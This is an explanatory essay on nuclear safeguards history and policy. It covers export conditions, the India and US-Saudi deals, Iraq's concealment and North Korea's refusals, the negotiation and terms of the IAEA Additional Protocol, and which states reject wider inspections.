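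The rule looked tougher than anything exporters had agreed to in the 1970s, but it made them lose fewer sales. South Africa had joined the NPT in 1991, Argentina and Brazil had signed their agreement with the IAEA, and France was about to join the NPT. India, Pakistan and Israel were the main customers that the rule still excluded. Buyers' growing acceptance of safeguards therefore probably helped exporters to agree, just as pressure from exporters helped persuade buyers. Compliance was not perfect. In 2001 Russia shipped fuel to Tarapur and claimed the safety exception, although most other members objected.

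The United States, which had done most to promote the condition, later sought the largest exemption from it. In 2006 Congress passed a law allowing nuclear trade with India even though India had not accepted comprehensive safeguards, and on 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India as well. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last members to drop their objections. India had promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, place the civilian plants under permanent IAEA safeguards, sign an Additional Protocol and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

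Supporters of the exemption argued that three decades of refusing to trade had neither disarmed India nor brought it into the NPT. Under India's plan, inspectors would have access to 14 of the 22 power reactors it had or was building, up from only a few. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, backed the deal. Critics replied that India would get the trade that other countries had earned by giving up nuclear weapons. India was also short of uranium, so imports for its power stations would free domestic uranium for bombs. India also chose which plants counted as civilian.

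Despite the promised commercial benefits, no US company has sold India a reactor since 2008, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), which also reports criticism that India's Additional Protocol is a weak version of the model. Inspectors did gain access they would probably not have had otherwise, as supporters had argued, but this did not stop India making weapons material elsewhere. The exemption also gave other governments a reason to think that they too could get what they wanted by holding out. China later supplied more reactors to Pakistan, which had not accepted comprehensive safeguards either, on the disputed ground that an earlier contract covered the reactors.

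### The Additional Protocol as a condition of supply

Exporters next tried to require the Additional Protocol, which helps inspectors look for undeclared activities, but succeeded only for the most sensitive goods. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that members should export enrichment and reprocessing technology only to countries with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. As the Arms Control Association explains, a country still waiting for its protocol can qualify through other safeguards agreed with the IAEA, "including a regional accounting and control arrangement". That wording suits Argentina and Brazil, which have such an arrangement, ABACC, but no Additional Protocol. The rule does not cover ordinary power reactors or their fuel.

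The United States pressed for more in its own agreements. Section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act requires a cooperation agreement before major nuclear exports and sets nine conditions, including comprehensive safeguards for countries without nuclear weapons. The US can also demand its goods back if such a partner breaks its IAEA agreement, a penalty the IAEA could not impose by itself. The Additional Protocol is not one of the nine conditions, but under the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, presidents must either require it or send Congress a written justification. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed to adopt an Additional Protocol and give up enrichment and reprocessing, terms that American officials call the "gold standard".

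Saudi Arabia refused both terms through more than a decade of talks, and the Trump administration dropped them. The two governments signed a 30-year agreement in July 2026. Saudi Arabia has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 2009 and in 2024 gave up an exemption from most of its inspection procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. A separate US–Saudi safeguards agreement now also allows IAEA inspections with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already on site, but only at sites where the two countries cooperate. The Arms Control Association concludes that inspectors would probably have no right under it to visit undeclared sites elsewhere. In that respect, the arrangement resembles the item-specific safeguards of the 1960s. The 30-year agreement also provides for a two-year joint study, after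 which the parties could agree to enrich uranium in Saudi Arabia.

Supporters of the deal say the alternative is worse. Saudi Arabia has long said it could turn to China or Russia, as The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* reports, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio argues that the deal keeps those rivals out. As a senator, Rubio co-wrote a bill that would have required the Additional Protocol and a ban on enrichment in any Saudi deal. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, has called the inspection terms satisfactory, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026).

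Saudi Arabia can credibly threaten to buy reactors elsewhere. It has invited bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules do not require an Additional Protocol for reactor sales. Its threat to buy enrichment technology elsewhere is less credible, because China and Russia belong to the Group and have not supplied Saudi Arabia with that technology, and Russia's state nuclear company prefers to sell fuel for a reactor's whole life. The United States may therefore have given up more than competition required, especially on enrichment, although two classified side letters make the full bargain hard to judge.

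As of 4 December 2026, the Senate had not voted on a resolution to block the agreement. Both houses would have to pass it by mid-December, and the president could veto it, so AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, expected the agreement to take effect that month. Trump has also said that Saudi Arabia must first normalise relations with Israel, but the text does not include that condition. The concession could spread to other states. According to AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobby group critical of the Saudi terms, the Emirates' agreement lets them seek new terms if a neighbour gets a better deal. In NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), Matthew Bunn, a Harvard proliferation expert, said that Iran would be less likely to accept intrusive inspections if Saudi Arabia did not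 have to.

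## Iraq, North Korea and the Additional Protocol, 1991–2014

During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were trying to build a bomb, partly in buildings next to the ones the inspectors visited. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The discovery led to the largest widening of the IAEA's authority since the NPT. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), funded by the US Department of Energy, blames the failure to detect the programme mainly on the design of the safeguards system rather than on the inspectors' work.

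### How Iraq passed its inspections

Iraq belonged to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory at its Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and inspectors could routinely visit only agreed strategic points inside those three facilities. Elsewhere on the site, Iraqi scientists separated plutonium from uranium they had secretly irradiated, made uranium compounds for enrichment, and tested electromagnetic separators, which use magnets to separate uranium-235 from heavier uranium. Iraq was also building or running larger plants at undeclared sites elsewhere in the country, including two for electromagnetic enrichment, one for gas centrifuges, and one at Al Atheer for developing and making weapons.

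Iraq violated its agreement by hiding nuclear material, but the agreement also let it conceal much legally. Iraq reported the uranium concentrate it imported from Niger and Portugal but did not have to report the more than 100 tons it produced at home, because full safeguards began only once uranium was pure enough for fuel or enrichment. It did not have to declare factories that made magnets or centrifuge parts, because they handled no nuclear material. Foreign suppliers did not have to tell the IAEA what equipment they had sold. Iraq could also keep a new plant secret until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when the plant could be nearly finished.

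Material accountancy starts from what a state declares, so it could not have exposed any of this. Inspectors had concentrated on the correctness of a state's declaration (whether what it declared was accurate) and lacked a check on its completeness (whether it had declared everything).

The IAEA also got little help from foreign intelligence services. In the year before the war, governments were tracking and intercepting Iraq's centrifuge purchases but gave the Agency no evidence of them. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that the evidence may not have pointed to particular places. At least one government suspected the Tarmiya enrichment plant before the war, but the Agency would probably have needed a much stronger case than that tip to ask for a special inspection.

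### The powers that defeat imposed on Iraq

Security Council Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April 1991, set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to declare its nuclear weapons material and facilities within 15 days, hand any weapons-usable material to the IAEA, and accept the destruction or removal of the rest of the programme. A new UN Special Commission had the same task for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and could name extra sites for the nuclear inspectors to search. After Iraq tried to hide equipment, Resolution 707 demanded unrestricted access to every place, record and vehicle, and banned nearly all nuclear work in the country.

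Iraq resisted the inspections from the start. Intelligence from member states led the second inspection team to hidden enrichment equipment, and when inspectors photographed trucks carrying it away, Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. In September 1991 the sixth team found documents from the weapons programme, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for four days before letting them leave with copies.

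IAEA officials then identified the buildings and machines that had to be destroyed, and Iraqi workers demolished them while inspectors watched. The workers blew up the main buildings at Al Atheer in 1992. By February 1994 the Agency had removed the last highly enriched uranium from Iraq. This was the closest inspectors had come to enforcing an agreement, because they could require a government to destroy its own property.

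The inspectors still could not force their way into sites. They depended on the Security Council's threats and on an embargo that the Council, not the inspectors, controlled. Iraq could not freely sell its oil until the Council agreed that it had disarmed. Any permanent member could therefore use its veto to keep the sanctions in place, whereas a veto usually blocks sanctions.

Inspectors had unrestricted access, but four years of the most intrusive nuclear inspections ever did not reveal Iraq's crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel. Iraq had started the effort after invading Kuwait in 1990, and admitted it after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in 1995.

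The arrangement also lasted only as long as the major powers supported it. As the Council divided over Iraq, cooperation broke down, and inspectors left in December 1998 just before American and British air strikes. They returned in 2002 and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme before the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. American investigators later reached the same conclusion, which suggests that the forced disarmament had worked.

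These inspections took place outside the ordinary safeguards system, and no other state had to accept their terms. But they let the IAEA try methods it could use elsewhere. Iraq was where it first analysed traces of nuclear material on surfaces, made substantial use of intelligence from governments, and pieced together a picture of a whole country's nuclear activities from scattered sites.

### Special inspections and North Korea's refusal

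Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, asked member states to give safeguards "sharper teeth". He began with a power the Agency already had, special inspections. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the Agency's right to carry them out, including at undeclared places, but said it expected them only "on rare occasions". It also left out a sentence Belgium wanted on using information from third parties, including governments' intelligence. The Board went further on new plants, asking states to report them as soon as they decided to build. This closed the 180-day gap for each state once it had updated its detailed arrangements with the IAEA.

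North Korea soon tested the reaffirmed right. Its comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and it declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium from a few dozen damaged fuel elements in a single operation. IAEA samples showed that it had carried out several.

Plutonium can be dated because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes most of the americium, which resets the clock:

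Age in years ≈ 20.6 × ln(1 + americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241)

A ratio of 0.05 means the plutonium was separated about one year earlier, 0.10 about two years and 0.16 about three. If all the plutonium had come from one operation, every clean sample should give roughly the same date. Different dates suggest several operations, although traces from different batches can mix and make the dates less clear. The dates do not show how much plutonium North Korea had made, so the inspectors needed to examine the waste.

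The United States then gave the IAEA satellite images of two structures that looked like disguised waste stores. North Korea called them military sites and refused entry. In February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, and when North Korea refused again he took the matter to the Board. The American images reportedly left the Board "stunned to silence", and it accepted them as evidence and demanded access. North Korea responded by threatening to leave the NPT. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but did not force it to.

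Negotiations with the United States led to the Agreed Framework of 1994, under which North Korea froze its plants at Yongbyon and the IAEA monitored the freeze. The framework postponed the full check of North Korea's past plutonium production until a later stage that was never reached. The IAEA had enough authority to detect the problem and make a finding, but a determined government could still keep inspectors out. The only earlier special inspection, in Romania, had been easier because the new government itself had asked the IAEA to clarify its predecessor's activities.

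South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, and the IAEA's General Conference asked the Agency to check that the country's declaration was complete. Inspectors questioned officials about a nuclear test shaft beneath a concrete vehicle-maintenance pad in the Kalahari Desert. In 1993 South Africa disclosed that it had built and dismantled six bombs. It let inspectors visit any relevant place and interview former staff. The inspectors found no sign that its declared inventory was incomplete. The case showed that inspectors could check whether a declaration was complete, but only with far more cooperation than a comprehensive safeguards agreement required.

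### Programme 93+2

In 1993 Blix's outside advisers recommended looking systematically for undeclared activities. The staff then spent two years testing their ideas under Programme 93+2. Mayhew explains in *Proactive or Reactive* that the name came from the programme's 1993 start and two-year mandate. The work had an informal deadline, since NPT members were due to decide in 1995 whether to extend the treaty.

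Germany worried that the IAEA would look like an "international police force", and India spoke of "police on the prowl". Developing countries feared that the cost would come out of their technical assistance. Blix had already asked what members were prepared to give up for confidence that a country was keeping its promise.

The Secretariat sorted its proposals by the authority they required. Part I contained measures the Secretariat could introduce under existing agreements, including environmental sampling where inspectors already had access, remote monitoring, unannounced routine inspections, and analysis of published sources. Part II contained measures that needed a state's further consent, such as access to whole nuclear sites and to places that held no nuclear material.

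Environmental sampling was the most important measure in Part I. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in individual dust particles. If a plant claims to enrich uranium to 4%, a particle enriched to 60% needs an explanation. INFCIRC/153 permits "other objective methods which have been demonstrated to be technically feasible", so the legal case rested partly on showing that the technique worked. Germany had doubted its reliability in 1993, and India and China were still raising questions in 1994. Trials in 12 countries then helped answer them. In June 1995 the Board took note of the plan to introduce the Part I measures and urged states to cooperate. Good performance in tests and in North Korea helped inspectors gain wider powers, although Iraq had created the demand for them.

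In March 1995 the Board stated that safeguards under comprehensive agreements should verify the correctness and completeness of a state's declarations, and give credible assurance that the state had no undeclared nuclear activities. It did not yet decide which new powers this would require.

### The negotiation in Committee 24

The Secretariat turned Part II into a draft protocol. The United States wanted the Board to adopt it in June 1996, but after 12 hours of debate the Board gave the draft to a new committee, its twenty-fourth, open to all IAEA members. Committee 24 met from July 1996 to April 1997. The Board approved the finished text, the Model Additional Protocol, on 15 May 1997.

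The Secretariat had already narrowed the text before the committee met. It dropped early proposals to have inspectors check that imported equipment had reached its declared destination and to require reports on industrial and military sites near nuclear plants. It also gave up a firm requirement to report equipment with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses. Brazil pointed out that one of its installations bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, all of which might face inspection under the proposed rules. The Secretariat replied that it did not expect to ask for access to such firms. The final Protocol required reports on manufacturing only for a short list of specialised nuclear items and activities.

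Fairness was the hardest issue, because states without nuclear weapons did not want to accept new burdens while the five recognised nuclear-weapon states accepted none. In the second volume of the *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) judge that the Board could not have reached consensus without offers from those five. On the day the Board approved the Protocol, the United States promised to accept all of it except where national security was at stake. Britain and France offered measures connected with activities in states without nuclear weapons, including some inspector access. Russia and China made similar offers without inspector access. India, Pakistan and Cuba, which had only item-specific safeguards, opposed applying the Protocol to states like them, and about three-quarters of their statements in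 the committee made this objection.

Mayhew attributes the committee's success partly to keeping technical questions apart from politics. That may describe the line-by-line drafting, but the bargaining over who would be bound was political. Rosenthal and colleagues cite a German analyst who says a personal call from President Bill Clinton to Chancellor Helmut Kohl helped change Germany's reluctant position. They consider American leadership essential. As former participants and laboratory staff writing for the US government, they may overrate it, but Germany's change of position supports their view. They also credit the IAEA's steady technical work, industrial states' willingness to compromise, and the fact that defeated Iraq could not obstruct the talks.

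Mayhew notes that NPT members had drafted recommendations for stronger safeguards in 1990, before anyone had exposed Iraq's programme. Some reform might therefore have happened anyway, but governments with large nuclear industries seem unlikely to have accepted so much so quickly without the shock of Iraq.

### What the Additional Protocol requires

A state that adopts the Protocol must send the IAEA an expanded declaration within 180 days of its entry into force and update it every year. The declaration covers the following:

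- every building on each nuclear site, and what it is used for
- uranium mines, and stocks of material and waste that previously escaped ordinary inspection
- research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material
- factories that make certain sensitive items, such as centrifuge rotors
- exports of specialised nuclear equipment, which the state reports every quarter
- plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years

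Most of these entries cover something Iraq had been able to leave out. The IAEA can also compare one state's declaration with another's. If a neighbour reports selling centrifuge equipment to Norland, and Norland has declared no enrichment plant, the Agency can ask Norland to explain.

Inspectors may also visit places beyond the old strategic points, which the Protocol calls complementary access. It forbids them to check the declaration "mechanistically or systematically", so they cannot simply work through every address. Their rights depend on the place:

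| Place | Reason the IAEA needs | What the state must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a nuclear site; mines; declared stores of other uranium, thorium or waste | None specific: it may choose places selectively to check for undeclared activity | Access |
| Closed and dismantled facilities | To confirm that they are out of use | Access |
| Declared research without nuclear material; makers of listed equipment | A question or inconsistency in the declaration | Access, or every reasonable effort to answer by other means |
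| Any other place the IAEA names | A question or inconsistency in the declaration | Access for environmental sampling, or every reasonable effort to arrange it nearby or answer by other means |

Inspectors must normally give at least 24 hours' notice, whereas the Board's 1961 rules required at least a week. If they are already on a nuclear site for an inspection or design check, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Waiting for a visa could delay a visit, so the state must issue multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. If the state does not reject a newly designated inspector within three months, the inspector counts as accepted.

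In return, the state can insist on managed access, which means limiting what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, safety, security, or information that could help someone build a weapon. Suppose Norland adopts the Protocol and its closed workshop stands on the reactor site. During a routine inspection, the inspector asks to see the workshop on two hours' notice. Norland may cover a machine with a sheet or switch off a screen, but it must let her do what she needs to establish that nobody is doing undeclared nuclear work there. That would probably include taking swabs near the new ventilation stack.

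If the suspicious workshop belonged to a private company in a distant town, the inspector would have weaker rights. The IAEA would need to identify a question or inconsistency and would normally have to let Norland explain it first. Inspectors would begin with environmental samples and could look around the workshop only if the results did not resolve the question. Norland might say that its constitution protects the owner from searches and offer samples from the street instead. The Protocol's phrase "every reasonable effort" allowed governments to accept it without promising more than their own laws permitted, but it also gives an uncooperative government room to delay.

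The Protocol added no new penalties for a state that refuses access.

### Did INFCIRC/153 already cover undeclared activities?

The Protocol is voluntary, so lawyers still argue about what the IAEA may do in states that have only a comprehensive agreement. On the broad reading, these agreements already require it to look for undeclared material. One argument for this reading is that the Agency can hardly fulfil its duty to safeguard all of a country's peaceful nuclear material if it looks only at what the state has declared. Another is that its right to request special inspections at undeclared places would make little sense if it were not meant to look for anything there. Spain also argued in 1995 that the law of treaties requires parties to read an agreement in light of its purpose, and suggested that the Board could adopt an interpretive declaration.

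On the narrow reading, an obligation does not create the power needed to fulfil it. The detailed part of INFCIRC/153 confines routine inspectors to strategic points, and Egypt argued that the IAEA should interpret such agreements restrictively. Each agreement is a contract between the Agency and a particular state, so the Board cannot expand it by declaration. The IAEA's own Secretariat told the Board in 1995 that it should not read more authority into the agreements than they clearly implied.

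The Arms Control Law blog post *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014) defends the narrow reading against Laura Rockwood, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards lawyers. It argues that the 1990s negotiations show that governments treated new powers as something they still had to grant. It prefers the second volume of the American history to a source Rockwood had used, because the volume records what many governments said rather than mainly the US view.

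That volume does conclude that the Protocol's existence suggests, politically if not legally, that the IAEA cannot use the Protocol's measures where the Protocol is not in force. But this conclusion concerns inspectors' tools, and has much less bearing on whether they may investigate completeness at all. Rosenthal and colleagues also say that governments largely assumed they needed new authority to avoid a long and possibly inconclusive argument. This practical choice does not amount to an admission that existing agreements covered only declared material. The first volume states explicitly that the basic obligations in INFCIRC/153 cover both correctness and completeness.

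The broad reading is probably right about the IAEA's mandate, and the narrow reading about most of the Protocol's extra access. In a state without the Protocol, the IAEA may ask about a suspected secret plant, use satellite images and request a special inspection, but it cannot demand to see every building on a nuclear site with two hours' notice.

### The broader conclusion

The Protocol also allowed the IAEA to draw a stronger conclusion about a state. If a state has only a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA can normally conclude each year only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If the state also has the Protocol, the Secretariat can reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material there remained in peaceful use. To do so, it must find that the state has not diverted declared material and that there are no indications of undeclared material or activities.

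The IAEA Bulletin (1999) describes the reasoning behind this. A nuclear programme consists of connected activities that need particular equipment, buildings and material, and leave traces in the environment. Analysts check whether a state's declarations are consistent, then compare them with inspection results, trade reports and published sources. They would question a country that trains centrifuge engineers and buys special steel but declares no interest in enrichment.

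This is a different kind of finding from a plutonium balance, for which inspectors can estimate the chance of missing a given loss. Suppose that 1 in 100 states with the Protocol has a secret programme, that the IAEA would notice signs of 70% of such programmes, and that honest states never produce unexplained signs. A state with a clean record then has the following chance of hiding a programme:

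(0.01 × 0.3) ÷ (0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99) ≈ 0.3%

The clean record lowers the estimated risk of a secret programme from 1% to about 0.3%. If the IAEA would detect only 20% of such programmes, the estimate would fall to about 0.8%. Nobody knows the true detection rate, so the broader conclusion depends heavily on the analysts' judgement.

It also brings the state a practical benefit. If the IAEA is reasonably confident that a country has no hidden reprocessing plant, it can check used reactor fuel less often. The IAEA's advisers had suggested this trade in 1993, and it became part of the Agency's "integrated safeguards". Australia, where the Protocol first took effect, became the first state under integrated safeguards in 2001. Mayhew reports that the Board accepted the general framework in 2002 with fairly little discussion, and attributes this to close consultation, the momentum from the Protocol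 and the promise of savings.

### The dispute over the state-level concept

The same approach later caused a serious dispute. The Secretariat wanted to plan inspections and draw conclusions for each state as a whole, including states that had not adopted the Protocol, which it called the state-level concept. The older system inspected facilities of the same type in much the same way wherever they were. Now analysts would work out how a particular country might obtain material for a bomb and concentrate on the most plausible routes, so two countries with identical reactors could receive different inspections. For Norland, those routes might include reprocessing stolen fuel in a secret plant or irradiating undeclared uranium in its declared reactor.

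In 2012 Russia led objections that the Secretariat had developed this system without the Board's approval. Argentina, Brazil, Iran and other states also had doubts. The critics feared the IAEA would replace uniform technical criteria with political judgements about which states to trust, and would rely on intelligence that hostile governments had selected or invented. The General Conference asked the Director General, Yukiya Amano, to explain the system to the Board. His August 2013 report did not satisfy the critics, and the Secretariat held further consultations and produced a much longer document a year later.

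The Secretariat replied that the concept gave it no new rights and imposed no new obligations on states, and that inspectors would still have only the access each state's agreements allowed. The Secretariat would base any differences in how it treated states on objective factors, such as their nuclear facilities, the capability of their national accounting systems, and their record of cooperation with the Agency. It would assess information from other governments critically before using it. Supporters could add that the Board had endorsed checks on completeness in 1995 and had seen the idea of evaluating each state as a whole in the 2002 framework.

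The Secretariat had the stronger case on access, because deciding where to send inspectors within existing rights is ordinary management. The objectors had a better point about findings, because judging a state as a whole instead of applying fixed criteria gives the staff more influence over which countries come under suspicion, even if no inspector enters a new building. The timing of the dispute also makes sense, since integrated safeguards had offered fewer routine inspections to states that had accepted the Protocol, whereas the wider concept could bring closer scrutiny to states that had not.

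In September 2014 the Board took note of the longer document, a weaker step than approving it, but one the Board had also used in 1995 to let environmental sampling go ahead. The Secretariat kept using the concept, but it had given written assurances that governments could cite if it later claimed broader rights.

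## States that refuse wider safeguards

The Additional Protocol binds only the states that accept it. By the end of 2025, about three-quarters of the states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had accepted it. The rest include small countries with almost nothing to inspect, governments that object on principle, and a few states that inspectors have good reason to suspect. Four nuclear-armed states are further outside the system. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea left it.

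### What the IAEA can say about each state

Inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 checks at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2025, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news site's account of the IAEA's yearly Safeguards Statement. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states. How much it could conclude about each one depended mainly on the agreements that state had accepted:

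| Type of state | Number | Conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Protocol, evaluation finished | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement and Protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement, no Protocol | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement with an old small quantities protocol | 11 | None |
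| Iran | 1 | None for material declared earlier at several facilities |
| Item-specific agreements (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | The listed items remained in peaceful use |
| Nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful use, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows |

Iran has its own row because the published totals leave one state unaccounted for. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) describes that gap in the IAEA's conclusions about Iran.

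The 63 states in the second row have given inspectors the same legal rights as the 75 in the first row, but analysts have not yet ruled out undeclared activities there. A state can also lose the broader conclusion because of conditions outside its control. This happened to Ukraine in 2025, although the IAEA found nothing there to raise a proliferation concern.

The IAEA can conclude that a state's declared nuclear material is in peaceful use and still have serious doubts about the state's undeclared activities. Hiroshima Prefecture (2026) reports that the IAEA considers a building Israel bombed in Syria in 2007 very likely to have been a secret reactor. The Agency still concluded that Syria's declared material remained in peaceful use in 2024. Its inspectors had checked the small research reactor near Damascus, and the conclusion did not cover the bombed building.

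At the end of 2025, three NPT members without nuclear weapons still had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, so the IAEA could not draw safeguards conclusions about them. Guinea and Somalia brought their agreements into force in 2026. Equatorial Guinea is apparently the only one still without an agreement in force, though the Board has already approved its text.

### Small quantities protocols

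In 1974 the IAEA standardised the small quantities protocol, a supplement for states with little or no nuclear material. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, a state qualifies if it has only minimal amounts and keeps none in a nuclear facility. The original text suspends two important parts of a comprehensive agreement: the state's duty to send an initial report on all its nuclear material, and the IAEA's right to carry out verification in that state.

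This made the exemption circular. If Norland had one, it would qualify by having almost no uranium, but the IAEA would have no inspection or initial report to confirm that.

In 2005, the Board called the original text a weakness and approved a revised one that suspends fewer of the Agency's rights. It could not impose the new text, because each state had to accept it in an exchange of letters. By mid-2025, 86 states had the revised version and 13 still had the original, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). By then, the Agency had stopped drawing conclusions about states with the original text, citing the suspended rights and the time since 2005.

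The number of states without a conclusion for this reason fell from 15 at the end of 2024 to 11 a year later. Some governments may have acted because the missing conclusion embarrassed them, but the IAEA also sends staff to help with the legal work, and it is hard to tell which mattered more. Most of the remaining 11 probably have nothing to hide and few officials to spare. But the problem was more than paperwork, because Saudi Arabia also kept its original small quantities protocol until 2024, while it was planning a nuclear power industry.

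### India, Pakistan and Israel

India, Pakistan and Israel accept inspections only of listed facilities, material and equipment. Inspectors at a safeguarded power reactor in Pakistan can confirm that its fuel is still there. They have no right to visit the plants that make material for Pakistan's weapons, and the IAEA's yearly conclusion does not cover those plants. India's list grew after exporters exempted the country from their ban in 2008, but India still decides what goes on the list.

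India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so they do not break it by keeping inspectors out of their weapons plants. India and Pakistan tested nuclear devices in May 1998, and Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has any. The NPT reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that exploded a device before 1967, so all three would have to give up their weapons to join. Their main objection is to disarming, so gentler inspection procedures would do little to persuade them.

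### Why Brazil, Argentina and Egypt reject the Protocol

Brazil, Argentina and Egypt have comprehensive agreements and substantial nuclear programmes, but no Additional Protocol. Brazil has called proposals to make the Protocol a standard obligation "the wrong medicine for the ailments of the regime", according to the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace. In Brazil's view, states without nuclear weapons already carry most of the treaty's burdens while the nuclear-weapon states neglect their duty to disarm. Egypt rejects attempts to impose additional non-proliferation obligations, and has long objected to doing more while Israel stays outside the treaty.

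Brazil also argues that ABACC, its joint inspectorate with Argentina, is a substitute for the Protocol. Argentina relies on the same arrangement, and the two countries share an IAEA agreement, so it would be awkward for either to adopt the Protocol alone. The argument has some force, since inspectors from each country check a former rival and have a motive to look hard. But ABACC mainly checks the two countries' accounts of their nuclear material, while the Protocol is meant to find what those accounts leave out. Brazil probably also has commercial and military reasons for refusing, because it enriches uranium in centrifuges of its own design and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine.

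The European Union says that a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol together "represent the current verification standard under the NPT". The word "standard" matters legally because, if all NPT members accepted that reading of Article III, a state without the Protocol would fall short of its treaty obligations without having signed anything new. Brazil opposes the reading for that reason. The NPT's 2026 Review Conference ended without consensus, according to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, May and June 2026* (2026), so supporters of the reading did not get the conference's endorsement.

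The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect on 22 January 2021, requires any member that had a Protocol on that date to keep it or an equivalent. Members without one need only a comprehensive agreement.

### Voluntary offers and the unequal burden

China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States have voluntary offer agreements with the IAEA. Each government lists civilian facilities that inspectors may visit, and the IAEA selects some of them. The IAEA concluded that in 2024 material in the selected facilities had either stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn from safeguards as the agreements allow. An ordinary NPT member under a comprehensive agreement has no comparable freedom to withdraw material for weapons.

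Defenders of this arrangement can point out that inspections in these five countries would find little of interest. All five are known to have nuclear weapons, and the NPT does not forbid them to make more, so a complete account of France's civilian plutonium would not verify any promise not to build a bomb. Inspectors have limited time and can learn more elsewhere.

That addresses efficiency, but Brazil and Egypt are complaining about unfairness, much as West Germany and Japan did during the INFCIRC/153 negotiations. All five nuclear-weapon states now have Additional Protocols, but these are less demanding than the model protocol.

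The complaint is reasonable, but it does not show that inspectors can do without the Protocol in Brazil or Egypt. Refusing consent makes more sense as bargaining, since consent is one of the few things these governments can withhold. There is little sign that this has led to any disarmament since 1997.

### North Korea's withdrawal

Article X of the NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993, during the dispute over its waste sites, but suspended it one day before it was due to take effect. It announced its withdrawal again on 10 January 2003 (CNN, *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*, 2026), claiming that only one day of the notice period remained. NPT members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force in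 mid-2025, one more than it inspects, and the extra state appears to be North Korea.

The legal question has made no practical difference. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006, and inspectors have had no access since 2009. According to Hiroshima Prefecture, the IAEA has seen signs from outside the country that North Korea was again reprocessing fuel from its Yongbyon reactor. The IAEA keeps a team ready to return, but its return would require a political agreement, a North Korean request and the Board's approval.

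The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea, but they never brought inspectors back. In 2024 the Council lost its own means of monitoring the sanctions, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that reported violations. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up a separate monitoring team. It can publish evidence but does not represent the Council.

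### Does voluntary expansion miss the states that matter?

A state with a secret weapons programme has more reason than others to refuse wider inspections, so one might expect a voluntary system to reach mainly the states that matter least. The newest Protocols fit that expectation. Timor-Leste's entered into force in 2024, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines' in 2025, and Guinea's and Somalia's in 2026. More than half of all states with comprehensive agreements have a small quantities protocol, old or new, so a count of states exaggerates the coverage.

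By 2022, the IAEA had reported six states for non-compliance. Three of them, Romania, Iraq and Libya, now have Protocols in force, but none of the three accepted one while still pursuing a bomb. Romania accepted its Protocol after its revolution, Iraq after it was invaded, and Libya after it decided to give up its weapons programmes. North Korea and Syria have no Protocol in force, and Iran has ignored calls by the Board and the Security Council to apply its own, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States.

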